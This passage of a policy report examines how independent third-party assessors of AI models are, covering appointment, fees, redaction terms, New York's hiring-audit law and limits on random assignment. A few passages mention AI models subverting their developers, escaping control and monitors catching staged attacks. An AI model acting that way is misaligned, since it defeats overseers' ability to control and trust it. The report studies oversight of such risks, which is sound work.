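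To be fully independent, assessors need to control how a test is run as well as how it is designed. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that assessors who designed the work but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Design and operation were also split when national AI safety institutes tested AI agents together in 2025. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no indication in the records that it ran any models. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. A national institute can therefore depend on another government for its results even if it is independent of every developer.

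Assessors can use technical means to hide their test questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which Google could not see the prompts an evaluator used to test one of its Gemini models. This would have prevented the doubts about OpenAI's score on FrontierMath. The trial shows that the arrangement is possible. But the partners published the method without the model's score, so it is still unclear what a developer will do when its model does badly on a hidden test.

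Publication terms have changed quickly. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic made no redactions, that they changed only minor wording and some methods after Anthropic's comments, and that they expected different terms in future. METR's longer assessment, published two weeks later, was subject to the redaction terms described earlier.

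Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI's redaction right is narrower here. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The agreement also adds an unusual restriction that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

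Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring software was off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken recollection treated as fact. It may also keep the most candid evidence out of the report, though readers will learn that something is missing.

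The table matches each means of influence to the rules, the proposals and the nearest remedy that anyone has tried elsewhere.

| Means of influence | Rules and practice now | Proposals | Nearest tried remedy | What AI still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | EU developers find their own evaluators; the Commission can appoint experts for its own tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Random assignment in Gujarat; Norway's reviewers from a finance ministry list | Routine assessment by someone the developer did not choose |
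| Payment | AEF-1 rules out financial control by the developer; METR takes no company fees | A pooled fund; a clearinghouse | Gujarat's fixed fees from a central pool | Compulsory contributions and rewards for accuracy |
| Hope of future work | AEF-1's checklist asks about current jobs | Cooling-off periods; protection from retaliation | Gujarat's back-checks, which made leniency risky | Access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill |
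| Test conditions | EU code gives evaluators versions with few safeguards | Employee-level access | Norwegian reviewers' own cost estimates | A second team that repeats a sample of tests |
| Publication | Company redactions, which some assessors can flag | Redactions that expire; full reports to boards and sometimes regulators | Audit reports sent to Gujarat's regulator, though they achieved little until someone checked them | A neutral party to decide disputed cuts |

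### A compulsory audit that the client commissions

New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software but lets the client pick and pay the auditor. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the software, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the seller.

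The main measure is an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only to software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

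Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers with bad results also had the most reason not to publish them. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it when the numbers looked bad.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. The auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software sellers, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime because of vague definitions, which industry lobbying had narrowed, and the assumption that publishing a bias figure would be enough to stop employers from using biased software.

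The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's consumer department had received only two complaints about the law in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their test calls didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

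The penalties may have made it sensible for employers not to publish their results. The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost $546,500. If the department catches one offender in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000. To use invented figures for comparison, an employer who thinks publishing a bad ratio adds a 5% chance of a $2 million discrimination lawsuit would expect to lose $100,000 by complying. Most employers never faced a check, which would lower the expected fine further.

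Local Law 144 requires much simpler measurements than an AI safety audit, and its auditors don't need access to secret models, so its poor results are more worrying for AI developers' voluntary audits. The law also shows that when an audit is compulsory, the client can still decide whether the rule applies, whom to hire and whether the public sees a bad result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

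### Few assessors, secret models and moving targets

Random assignment needs several eligible assessors to choose from. Suppose twelve organisations test AI models but only four have the expertise to judge biological risks. Two of those four have hired people from the developer in the past four years, and a third is embedded at a competitor. If the conflict rules exclude those three, only one qualified assessor is left to choose. Strict conflict rules and random assignment can therefore work against each other until the field is larger.

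Staff are also scarce. Giving each of the six signatories of the White House accord a team the size of Apollo's at the same time would take 36 people, and covering four areas of risk would take 144. The teams would need specialists who understand frontier models, and the developers can offer them much more money.

The need for secrecy further reduces the number of assessors who could be assigned at random. Gujarat's factory owners risked little by letting an auditor measure chimney dust, but an unreleased model's weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a thief could do great damage with them. Assessors would need strong security before entering the draw, and only some organisations can afford it.

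A model may also change or be replaced before a four-month assessment of it ends. A developer can alter a model's behaviour in an afternoon by changing its instructions or tools, so an assessment can go out of date sooner than a factory audit, which remains roughly valid until someone alters the plant. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that assessors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

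In one respect, back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories. A developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, whereas the smoke that an auditor measured last week has gone. The difficulty is that the same model can answer the same question differently each time, as *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. Suppose an assessor reports that monitoring software caught 46 of 50 staged attacks, and a second team catches 41 of 50. The pooled success rate is 87%, so the standard error of the difference is

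√(2 × 0.87 × 0.13/50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

The gap of 10 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 14% of the time. Docking the first assessor's pay on that evidence would be unfair. If each team ran 200 attacks and the success rates stayed the same, chance would produce such a gap only about 0.3% of the time. A bonus for accuracy could therefore work for large automated tests, provided the second team uses the same model, tools and scoring rules.

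It would work much less well for judgements. No second measurement can confirm that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", and two good reviewers could read the same confidential evidence differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is that people lose control of AI. Developers don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. She wants the evidence to be public so that outsiders can develop the missing standards.

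Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo will examine four such claims in its work at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. These claims are specific enough to be proved false, which is an advance. But the developer and assessor must first agree on which claims to test, and the assessment can't falsify any they leave out.

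### The case for leaving developers some control

Developers have serious reasons to want a say in who gets access to their systems and what those people publish, and the strongest is security. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence institute RUSI, matches different kinds of outside access to the threats they create. If a company has to admit any assessor on a public list and that assessor's laptop is stolen, the company suffers, and everyone else may too.

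A competitor's stake in an assessor is a related worry. OpenAI has chosen an assessor in which Anthropic invested, but it might reasonably have objected if that assessor had been assigned at random. Bak-Coleman raises the investment as a threat to honest findings, while a developer would worry about its secrets. Barring a developer's competitors from holding stakes in its assessor would therefore serve both readers and developers.

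Client control can also encourage candour. A developer with a right to redact has less reason to restrict access, and engineers may speak more freely if a half-remembered remark can't end up in the news. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside work should fit its purpose, and a developer usually knows best which of its internal tests would benefit most from outside review. Brundage and colleagues would also guarantee developers a structured chance to correct factual errors.

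These arguments support letting a developer reject an assessor on security grounds before a random draw, withhold details that would help a competitor or an attacker, and respond publicly to factual errors. The developer can do all this without choosing its favourite among the assessors who pass the security check, approving their conclusions, or ending their access because it dislikes a report. The hardest case is still a trade secret that is also evidence of danger. The developer and assessor can sincerely disagree about whether to publish it, and at present the developer decides.
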